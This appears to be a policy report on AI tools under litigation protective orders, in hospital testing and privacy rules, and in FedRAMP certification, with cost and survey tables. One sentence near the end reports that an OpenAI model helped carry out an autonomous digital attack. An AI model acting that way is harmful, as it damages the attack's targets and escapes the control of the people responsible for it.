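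Some judges cover AI tools in a standing order that applies to all their cases. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that on 27 May 2026 a California magistrate judge refused the AI changes that the defendants in *Litton v. Roblox* wanted in the model protective order, because his standing order already covered AI tools. A general rule spares a litigant from negotiating with a company's lawyers, but the litigant has to find and understand it. Under one standing order, quoted in EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects AI Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026), people without lawyers are expected to be "competent and knowledgeable" about evolving legal standards on generative AI, just as lawyers are.

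### Whether one person could comply

Judge Braswell thought that suitable accounts might be available only through an organisation's purchasing process or at a price a self-represented litigant was unlikely to pay. This is truer of some kinds of account than of others.

The table compares the Morgan conditions with OpenAI's terms, as described earlier in this report. Its costs are for one litigant over a year, at typical 2025 prices.

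| Account | No training on inputs | Deletion on request | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Fails by default; the user can switch training off | Doubtful | $0 |
| Paid individual plan | Same as free | Doubtful | About $240 |
| Small-team business plan | Passes by default | Arguable | About $720 |
| API, paid by use | Passes by default | Arguable | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
| Enterprise contract with zero retention | Passes | Passes | Negotiated, often only with organisations |
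| Self-hosted open-weight model | No provider receives the inputs | The owner deletes the files | About $2,000 for a machine |

Paying for an individual plan does almost nothing to help a litigant comply, because the plan has the same consumer terms as a free account. Switching training off is probably not enough either, since the clause requires a contract that forbids training, and the user can turn training back on.

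Business plans and API accounts do better on the training restriction, but whether they comply overall depends on how a judge reads the clause that bars a provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". A strict opponent might argue that this forbids all storage. Only zero retention would then comply, and one person probably could not get that from OpenAI. The better reading is that the clause forbids only storage for training, because a right to have documents deleted would be pointless if the provider could never store them.

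The deletion condition is harder to judge. A customer on a small plan can delete a conversation, but the provider may keep a copy for some time afterwards, and the clause sets no deadline. AI providers also often run their services on other companies' computers. The clause allows this disclosure to third parties if those companies accept equally protective duties. A single customer can read the provider's terms on this but cannot change them.

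So a litigant could arguably comply for a few hundred dollars a year. The small-team figure is based on $30 per user per month with a minimum of two users. An API account could cost less. If 10,000 pages come to about five million tokens, one reading costs $15 at $3 per million tokens, and twenty cost $300. By comparison, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the fee for filing a federal civil case as $405. The money would still stop some people, but the judge probably overestimated the price of a qualifying account. Using an API account also requires the skill to connect it to other software, and some business plans may not be open to individuals.

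Self-hosting serves the clause's purpose best, but it fits the wording poorly because the clause allows an AI platform only where a contract binds the provider, and someone who runs a downloaded model has no provider. A careful litigant would ask the judge to confirm that self-hosting is allowed before spending $2,000 on a machine that runs a weaker model.

The greater difficulty is knowing in advance whether an account qualifies. According to Bloomberg Government's article, no binding precedent settles which tools or minimum terms are acceptable. A company can ask its lawyers whether the contract qualifies, but a self-represented litigant has to guess, and violates a court order if the guess is wrong.

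*Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, illustrates the risk. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), Alan Tillman, who is defending a trademark case without a lawyer, told Airbnb that he had held at least a Business-level ChatGPT account throughout. He kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex program read them there. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files was the same as submitting them.

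The protective order required Tillman to certify three safeguards in writing before submitting anything to an AI tool, including that he could delete all confidential information from it. He never provided the certification, and later said he could erase his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Judge Wieland permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the rest of the case or to strike his AI-assisted filings.

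Tillman's mistake was partly avoidable, since Airbnb had reminded him of the procedure by email in April and he had promised to follow it. But his business account did not solve his problem, because the Kansas order required him to vouch for facts about the provider's systems. Under the Morgan clause, a litigant need only keep a contract in which the provider makes the promise. That is much easier for one person to prove, and it gives the producing party almost as much protection, because an individual's word about OpenAI's backup systems offers little assurance.

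### What AI does for people without lawyers

How much a litigant loses under these orders depends on how much AI would have helped. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases, and 46 million docket entries, which record the filings and orders in each case. About 11% of cases involved a party without a lawyer for two decades, including 11.4% in the 2023 financial year, but the share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, almost entirely because more plaintiffs sued without a lawyer.

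The rise came mainly in types of cases where people already often lacked lawyers, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely appeared in patent, insurance and product liability cases. By mid-2025, a self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Cases with lawyers on both sides went from 18.2 to 22.5.

To test for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed with and without a lawyer, but under-represents those filed without one. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so the study has no comparison group, and Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect.

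Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that hardship and politics explain the rise at least as well as AI does. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts cannot afford lawyers. Self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. The largest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination were withdrawing from that work. These are good objections to attributing the whole increase to AI, and a study without a comparison group can't refute them. However, hardship and politics explain less well why docket activity also rose in cases with lawyers.

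Georgetown Law's criticism of the detector is weaker. It notes that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text and that such tools often flag the writing of non-native English speakers. But Pangram falsely flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text. Georgetown Law also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented. It is right that paraphrasing hides AI text from detectors, but that would mean the true share is higher than 18%.

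Neither side has shown that AI helps people win. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, while dismissals by a judge rose from 60% to 63%. Shah and Levy call these outcomes broadly stable, while Georgetown Law stresses the fall in losses. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

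These figures also provide little evidence about the stage of a case that protective orders restrict. A plaintiff writes the complaint before receiving any confidential documents, so the Morgan clause does not restrict the kind of help that the study detects. Cases that end within six months often end before much discovery takes place. The clause applies later, when a litigant has to search thousands of pages for the few that matter. Lawyers already use AI for that work, and the judge in *Jeffries* thought it indisputable that AI can automate many such tasks, from summarising documents to drafting questions for witnesses. The same tools would probably help a person working alone even more, but nobody has measured this.

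### The case for the orders

Much of the confidential material in a lawsuit concerns people who are not parties to it. If a former colleague asked an AI tool for a summary, the statements of the more than 30 witnesses in V2X's investigation might end up in the provider's records. The witnesses have no say in which tool he uses and may never learn of it. In *Jeffries*, the judge noted that the defendants' employees and correspondents had not consented to such use, which could violate the GDPR. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* adds that companies hand over large amounts of information with little bearing on the claims, and that public AI tools could expose it.

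The judge in *Jeffries* also argued that the restriction helps the party receiving documents. Without it, companies might produce less or redact more, since anything they handed over could end up in a public AI system. This matters most to plaintiffs like Morgan, who depend on documents the other side holds. The judge offered no evidence that companies behave this way, but the incentive is clear, and Morgan's account of the insurance policy describes a company doing much the same. That account may show that clear AI terms lead companies to produce documents sooner, or that companies use AI as an excuse to delay documents they owe anyway.

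The size of the risk is uncertain. The residents in *Jeffries* complained that the defendants had submitted no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert and pointed to no specific documents that would cause harm. The judge accepted the risk anyway, because the residents had not directly answered the defendants' argument that data in a public tool is practically impossible to delete. But the judge dismissed the residents' claim about costs because they had not quantified it. The court therefore had no estimate of the harm per user or the cost of complying, both of which the threshold model uses, and it held only the missing cost estimate against the party that had not supplied it.

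The defence is stronger for the Morgan clause than for the wider orders. The clause's conditions match the dangers, it doesn't restrict non-confidential documents, and it allows any tool whose provider makes the required promises. A blanket ban like the one in *Fiorito* prevents few additional leaks if enterprise contracts are reliable, and it makes AI unavailable to litigants who could have paid for a safe tool.

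### Narrower ways to protect the same documents

Marking fewer documents confidential would shrink the problem without exposing legitimate secrets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* already require parties to list narrow categories, such as medical records or tax returns, and do not allow an order that covers whatever a party chooses to designate. If the other side challenges a marking, the party that wants secrecy must prove it is needed. Challenges still take effort, because the parties must meet and hold a telephone conference with the judge before filing any motion. This remedy also would not help under an order like the one in *Jeffries*, which applies whether or not a document is confidential.

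A judge could also remove the doubt about which tools qualify. The original order in *Jeffries* required a party to give notice before using a particular AI tool, so that the other parties could object. Under such a rule, a self-represented litigant would learn of a problem before breaking the order, unlike Tillman. A court could go further and publish a list of accepted accounts. Someone would have to update the list as providers change their terms, but one clerk could do this for thousands of litigants.

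A judge could deal with the price by making the company that wants the restriction pay for a compliant account, since Rule 26(c) allows a protective order to allocate expenses. The account would cost V2X $720 a year, less than two hours of a lawyer's time at a hypothetical $400 an hour. The litigant would have to hold the account in his own name, since an account that V2X controlled might let its lawyers see his questions. The company would be paying for a protection it requested, and companies already bear most of the cost of producing their own documents. They would still object that they should not have to equip their opponents.

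Courts or public law libraries could instead supply the tool themselves and spread one fixed cost over many users. A hypothetical $1 million annual contract would cost about $24 for each of the 41,490 self-represented cases filed in 2025. On the related question of access to documents, a New York federal court said in August 2026 that a party without a lawyer must have access to the materials a lawyer would receive, as EDRM's *How Does an "Attorney's Eyes Only" Order Apply to an Unrepresented Party?* (2026) reports. That case was not about AI, and a right to receive documents does not by itself include software to read them. A court that offered such software would have to keep its own judges and the opposing party from seeing what litigants typed into it.

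## Hospital duties to test AI tools and protect patient data

A litigant under a protective order can sometimes spend a few hundred dollars on an AI account that satisfies the court. American hospitals need a similar contract before an AI company may handle their patients' records. Health organisations also want hospitals to test each tool on their own data before and during use, a process called local evaluation. A small hospital may treat too few patients to do this well, however much it spends.

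### Binding law and voluntary guidance

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires a hospital to sign a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. This contract, called a business associate agreement, limits how the company may use the information and requires it to protect the information and report breaches. Staff may not put patient records into an ordinary consumer AI account because it comes without this agreement. A hospital does not need the agreement to use a model it hosts itself.

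Hospitals can meet this condition more easily than a self-represented litigant can, because companies that sell to hospitals expect to sign. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals in a 2025 survey used AI that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. These tools need patient information, and 85% of the hospitals with generative AI got at least some of their generative AI from a third-party developer. Unless hospitals are ignoring HIPAA on a large scale, most have found a vendor willing to sign.

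The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* lists the main other federal rules that apply to AI in hospitals. None is a general requirement to test a purchased tool on local patients, although a hospital that never checks for bias may not know whether it is discriminating.

| Duty | Who must act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a data agreement | Hospital and vendor | Binding under HIPAA |
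| Test AI medical devices before sale | Manufacturer | Binding under Food and Drug Administration rules |
| Avoid discriminating against patients | Any provider that takes federal money | Binding |
| Disclose information about AI in certified health software | Software vendor | Binding, but the government is cutting the requirements |
| Test the tool locally, monitor it and run a governance committee | Hospital | Guidance |

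The disclosure duty matters most to hospitals that can't do their own testing. Since the start of 2025, vendors of certified software have had to supply a "model card" describing how each tool that supports clinical decisions was built and tested, according to Healthcare Dive. The federal office for health IT, ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove this requirement. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*, issued in 2026, cuts certification requirements to reduce developers' costs. If it dropped model cards as proposed, hospitals without testing staff have lost their easiest source of information about these tools.

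The guidance comes mainly from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. In September 2025 they jointly published advice on governance, privacy, data security, safety reporting and checks for bias. The law firm Fenwick calls the advice non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. CHAI has since added playbooks on topics including oversight committees and supervising vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.

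In June 2026 the Joint Commission also launched a certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. The scheme is voluntary and doesn't validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Its leaders told Olsen (2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*) that they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, was the first health system to earn it. One early certificate is little evidence of who will hold them in five years, but the scheme could widen the gap between well and poorly resourced providers if insurers or accreditors began to expect it.

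### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national analyses of hospitals' local testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They used answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating or of missing an appointment. Of these hospitals, 61% tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias, meaning more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

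Testing was more common among hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems, or built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers as explaining that hospitals that built models tested more because building and testing take similar skills. But 79% of the hospitals with models used some from their electronic health record vendor, and 24% used only those. Hospitals tested billing and outpatient follow-up models less often than inpatient models. Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that tools for billing and scheduling can also end up "building barriers to care".

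Some of the remaining 39% did test their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the same 2023 survey and found that 63% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had tested some or a few. Nong's 61% therefore seems to count only the hospitals that tested most of what they used. In the 2024 survey, 71% had tested all or most models and 11% some or a few. Another 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey was addressed to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT.

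The average also hides a split between independent hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems. Here "most models" means all or most of them.

| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Users that test most models for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Users that test most models for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

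The gap in accuracy testing between system and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in one year, because the rate rose at system hospitals but not at independent ones. The fall from 44% to 41% at independent hospitals may be chance, since fewer than 200 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive AI. Hospitals also reported their own testing, and "tested" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at some past cases.

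The survey's wording explains part of the split. The question covered tests that used data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large system could truthfully answer yes if the system had run the test on patients elsewhere, while an independent hospital had to run its own test to answer yes.

### Why a small hospital cannot test well

Suppose a tool detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and has a true sensitivity of 80%. This means that it catches 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. To check the figure, a hospital runs the tool on patients whose diagnosis it already knows and counts how many of the real cases the tool caught. If p is the true sensitivity and n is the number of real cases, the result has a 95% margin of error of about

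1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 20 cases, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/20) = 0.175, or 17.5 points either way. With 400 cases, it is 1.96 × √(0.16/400) = 0.039, or about 4 points. The formula is only approximate for small samples, but a more exact method gives a range almost as wide. With that method, a hospital whose tool catches 16 of 20 cases can conclude only that the true sensitivity is probably between 58% and 92%.

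Only patients who have the condition count towards the sample size n. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital with 600 admissions a year sees 30 cases, so it would need more than 13 years to collect 400. A bigger budget could pay for better analysts, but it would not shorten the test, and the vendor would have replaced the tool long before the test ended. Yearly checks after installation would have the same problem, because each would rest on only 30 cases.

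A small test is still worth running because it can detect a gross failure. Suppose the hospital with 20 cases rejects any tool that catches 12 or fewer of them. It would wrongly reject a tool with 80% sensitivity only about 3% of the time, and would almost never accept one with 30% sensitivity. But it would accept a tool with 60% sensitivity on local patients 42% of the time. The test can easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy, which a hospital might expect when its patients differ somewhat from those the vendor used.

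Testing for bias takes even more cases, because each group of patients needs its own sample. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) describes an audit at Stanford, a well-funded academic centre, of a model that picks out patients for conversations about their future care. The audit covered 225 hospital patients, 99 of whom clinicians had judged suitable. The model identified 69% of these, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points by the formula above. The auditors could draw no conclusion for several groups with fewer than ten patients to count.

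They did find one warning sign. Clinicians agreed with 80% of the model's flags overall, but with only 29% for Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Part of that difference arises because clinicians judged only 16% of this group suitable, against 44% of all patients, and when suitable patients are rarer, more of the flags are false alarms. An equally accurate model would have been right on about half its flags in this group. The rest of the shortfall could come from a real weakness in the model or from the small sample, and a hospital with less data than Stanford would probably not have noticed the difference.

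### Which hospitals adopt AI first

Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals to estimate how much each characteristic mattered when the others were equal. Hospitals in systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals with record software from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 points more likely to use either kind. An operating margin in the top fifth made less difference than system membership or Epic software, adding 13 points for predictive AI and 11 for generative AI.

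A hospital's choice of record software affects its access to AI, because many AI tools come as features of that software. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, 49% of hospitals with Epic's software used generative AI inside their record system, against 3% of hospitals with software from CPSI/Evident, a smaller vendor. A hospital on the smaller system could afford an AI tool and still have to replace its record software to use one in this way.

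*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) removed this difference by studying only hospitals that use Epic. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals had adopted AI note-taking. After adjustment for other characteristics, adoption was 58% in the quarter of hospitals with the lowest margins and 68% in the quarter with the highest. It was 65% in metropolitan areas and 54% elsewhere. By ownership, it was 70% at nonprofit hospitals, 45% at government hospitals and 29% at for-profit hospitals.

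The low figure for for-profit hospitals suggests that adoption depends on priorities as well as resources. Need also seems to matter, since adoption was 73% among the hospitals with the most work per employee and 62% among those with the least. Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in an adopting system as an adopter, even if the system was still installing the tool, so actual use was probably lower. Their method also can't show whether a system left its small hospitals until last.

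*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a systematic review, found that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI, and that turnover makes this worse. The studies it covers don't establish that these shortages cause the other problems.

Generative AI may be narrowing some of these gaps. Critical access hospitals, which are remote and have about 25 beds or fewer, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, but not measurably less likely to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals see note-taking tools as low-risk and that these tools depend less on well-organised records. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Counting other generative AI tools as well, the 2025 figure was 77%.

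### Going without a tool or using an untested one

A stricter testing rule would protect patients from unsuitable AI tools, but it would also leave more hospitals without any. Without a useful tool, a hospital may miss a deteriorating patient whom the tool would have caught. But a hospital that uses an untested tool may rely on it for patients unlike those it was built for, and miss someone a doctor would otherwise have checked. Nong fears this second risk for rural and poorer hospitals, which buy models "off the shelf".

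The 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many hospitals are in each position.

| Position in 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| No predictive AI | 63% | 14% |
| Use it without testing most models for accuracy | 22% | 21% |
| Use it and test most models for accuracy | 15% | 65% |

Independent hospitals are more than four times as likely as system hospitals to have no predictive AI, while about the same share of each group uses it without consistent testing. But among hospitals that use predictive AI, 59% of independent hospitals don't test most of their models, compared with 24% of system hospitals. A patient at an independent hospital is therefore less likely to encounter a predictive tool, but any tool they encounter is less likely to have been tested locally.

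These surveys found unequal access to AI tools and unequal testing of them, but they didn't measure what happened to patients, so they can't show whether either has caused harm or which is worse. Which is worse depends on the tool. Doctors without a tool that drafts notes lose time, and doctors who have one can catch its errors fairly easily because they read each note before signing it. Errors are harder to notice when a tool decides which patients a nurse checks first.

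The surveys also provide little evidence that the testing guidance caused the gap in access. The guidance is voluntary, and many hospitals ignore it. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive AI but had not checked most of their models for accuracy, for bias or after installation, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. Some careful hospitals may have waited, though. Among those that carried out all three checks, 40% were already using generative AI and another 40% planned to adopt it within a year.

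A binding rule could have a larger effect. Suppose the government allowed predictive AI only in hospitals that test most of their models for accuracy, and no hospital changed its testing practices. Use would fall from 37% to 15% among independent hospitals and from 86% to 65% among system hospitals. The gap would stay at about 50 points, but system hospitals would be 4.3 times as likely as independent ones to use predictive AI, up from 2.3 times. System hospitals would also find it easier to start testing. If they all did so and the independent ones did not, the gap would be 71 points. The case for such a rule would then depend on how dangerous the untested tools were, and there are no national figures on that.

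### Ways to help small hospitals test

Pooling results is the only remedy that directly addresses the shortage of cases. If 20 hospitals have 20 sepsis cases each and all run the same test, together they have 400 cases and a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. They also split the fixed cost of designing the test and hiring someone to analyse it. They don't need to share patient records, because each hospital can run the test itself and report only how many cases it had and how many the tool caught.

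However, a pooled result describes the average hospital and can hide poor performance at one of them. If a tool's sensitivity is 81% at 19 of 20 hospitals and 61% at the other, the average is still 80%. Grouping hospitals with similar patients and equipment would reduce this risk, and each hospital could still run its own small test to catch a severe failure.

Multi-hospital systems already work somewhat like this, and their higher testing rates are the best evidence in favour of pooling. The evidence is indirect, because hospitals in systems also tend to differ in money, software and staff, and none of these surveys followed hospitals before and after they joined a shared service. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) found that system members were 31 to 39 points more likely than independent hospitals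 to use each kind of AI both inside and outside their record systems. Differences between rural and urban hospitals were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and Yan recommend evaluating shared expertise as a remedy but don't treat it as proven. Their results suggest that a scheme for independent hospitals would be better targeted than one for rural hospitals, some of which already belong to large systems.

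Partnerships with academic centres would give poorly resourced hospitals the skills to test AI tools. Nong and colleagues favour connecting these hospitals to "evaluative capacity" elsewhere over broad new regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). But testing a tool on a university hospital's patients would repeat the problem with off-the-shelf tools, because those patients may differ from a rural hospital's as much as the vendor's did. University analysts would do more good by working on data from a group of small hospitals.

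Duties on vendors would reach the most hospitals for the least effort. Four in five hospitals that use predictive AI get some of it from their electronic health record vendor, so a requirement on a few companies would cover most of the market. A vendor with hundreds of hospital customers could also publish a tool's accuracy separately for small and large hospitals, which no single hospital could work out.

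Vendors may influence how much hospitals test their AI tools. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% of those with the leading vendor's record software tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other software. The leading vendor might offer better testing tools, or the hospitals that buy its software might be more likely to test anyway. Vendors also have a commercial interest in favourable results, so someone independent would need to check their figures. Requiring vendors to supply model cards is a much weaker duty, because the cards describe whom a tool was built for and not how it performs locally, but this is the vendor duty that ONC proposed to abolish.

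Shared testing would still need funding. Richwine and colleagues name the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible way to build AI capacity in rural and critical access hospitals. An independent hospital in a poor urban area may have the same shortage of analysts and the same unsuitable software, but it would need another source of money.

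## Government approval of AI suppliers and tools

An independent hospital usually has to test its AI tools alone, but American federal agencies share some of the work of checking theirs. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services, meaning software that runs on the supplier's computers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are cloud services, so before an agency can use one, FedRAMP normally has to certify it and the agency's own officials have to issue an "authority to operate", in which they accept the remaining risk.

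### Finding a sponsor

FedRAMP's original process depended on other agencies. A joint board of three departments picked some suppliers to review itself, and any other supplier needed an agency to sponsor it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), by the auditors who work for Congress, sets out the sponsored route, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The supplier may hire an outside assessor to check whether it is ready.
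2. It finds an agency willing to sponsor it, and the two plan the work with FedRAMP's staff.
3. It writes a security plan. The assessor tests the service and reports any weaknesses, and the supplier schedules the repairs.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews the file and issues its authority to operate.
5. FedRAMP's staff review the assessor's work and list the service as authorised.

Other agencies can then rely on the same file when they issue their own authority to operate.

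Suppliers and the agencies that sponsor them both pay for approval. Eight suppliers gave GAO cost estimates for 2020 to 2022, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates aren't comparable because they cover different expenses. One supplier reported $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for its assessor, labour and rebuilding its systems. Sponsoring agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 per service.

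Total approval times are harder to determine. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it was finishing its own review in less than its 30-day target, but that figure excludes the assessor's tests, the agency's review and the search for a sponsor.

Finding a sponsor is difficult because the sponsor pays for a result that every other agency can use, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. Four suppliers, two of them small businesses, told GAO they struggled to find a sponsor, and that some agencies wanted a service but didn't want to bear the cost of sponsoring it. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time. Two large departments, Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, accounted for 64 of the 82 sponsorships that five of these agencies reported. GAO's sample wasn't representative, but the split suggests that a few big departments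 largely decide which products smaller agencies can buy.

These costs exclude small suppliers through the adoption threshold described earlier. A supplier that expects $100,000 a year from each agency would need 30 customer-years of revenue to recover $3 million. Some suppliers avoid part of the cost by partnering with a company whose platform is already certified. Vannevar, which sells AI systems for homeland security, obtained FedRAMP High authorisation through its partner Knox Systems (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*).

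### What FedRAMP 20x has changed

The government announced a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025 and opened it to all suppliers in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP now certifies these products itself, so a supplier no longer needs a sponsor, according to the assessment firm Schellman. Suppliers must also show measured results against "Key Security Indicators" instead of written descriptions of their safeguards. The sponsored route closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

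The new process sorts products into four classes. The counts below cover all types of cloud services and come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Closest old level | Open to applicants | Certified by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | 3 August 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | 12, all from the pilots |
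| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | About 14 from the pilots, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | Planned for early 2027 | None |

They include AI products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity's search service in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government in Class B. Nearly 100 more products are going through the process, including one from Anthropic.

Class A helps small suppliers the most. A supplier can enter with a recent SOC 2 Type II report, an audit of a company's security controls that many business software firms already buy, and using a FedRAMP assessor is optional (FedRAMP, 2026). Once a federal customer uses the service, the supplier has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026). A small firm therefore doesn't have to pay for the full process before it knows whether any agency wants its product. It still has to pay later, and if its only federal customer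 is small, the contract may not cover the cost.

Suppliers that haven't finished the process can also compete for some contracts. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a cloud supplier can win a contract without already being certified (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

So far, though, the best-known AI products to pass come from well-funded companies. Part of their head start came from FedRAMP's decision to limit the second pilot to firms that had passed the first, AI products it had given priority, and a few critical services (FedRAMP, 2026). It is too early to judge from the counts how small suppliers will do, because the open process was only three months old.

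### What a certificate protects

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into a Microsoft cloud service for government and stole emails from the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, among others. A break-in at one supplier can expose several agencies at once, and few agencies could inspect a company like Microsoft on their own. The incident therefore supports the case for checking suppliers, but according to ProPublica the service already had FedRAMP authorisation, which shows that the checks can fail.

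The same investigation describes a worse failure with GCC High, a Microsoft office suite for more sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. Reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. After 480 hours of work, they still didn't have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

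A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. His team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies already depended on it. The authorisation came with a report that warned of unknown risks. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

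GCC High had spread because agencies could use it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. A small supplier that failed to produce the same diagrams would have had few customers, so refusing it would have caused little disruption. In this case, FedRAMP was more lenient with a large company than it would probably have been with a small one.

Critics of FedRAMP say that it checks paperwork more than security. Suppliers choose and pay their own assessors, who may not want to lose a client. Two firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed from the company, according to a former reviewer. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, yet it completed a record 144 authorisations in the 2025 financial year.

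The reviewers' experience also partly supports the process. One told Justice officials that whenever the team had managed to see inside a hidden part of Microsoft's system, it had "uncovered an issue". Thorough review finds faults, and the GCC High case went wrong when FedRAMP accepted the product without finishing its review. The 20x indicators are meant to replace prose with evidence that staff can check faster, but it is too early to say whether they catch more faults.

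Certification also leaves out much of what a buyer of AI needs to know. The seven Key Security Indicators required for Class A cover logging changes, restricting network traffic, reviewing staff training, managing accounts, replacing passwords, reviewing incident procedures and securing information, but not whether a model gives accurate answers or stays within its instructions. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available through the authorised version of ChatGPT weeks after one of them helped carry out an autonomous digital attack. A certificate can help an agency judge where its data will go, but the agency still has to test the tool on its own work.

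### Agencies and towns without reviewers

GSA, the federal purchasing agency that houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies the information to decide for themselves, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". That works for a department with a security team, but many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review. GAO has since urged agencies to finish adopting key cloud security practices, such as continuous monitoring, without which they may not notice a break-in promptly.

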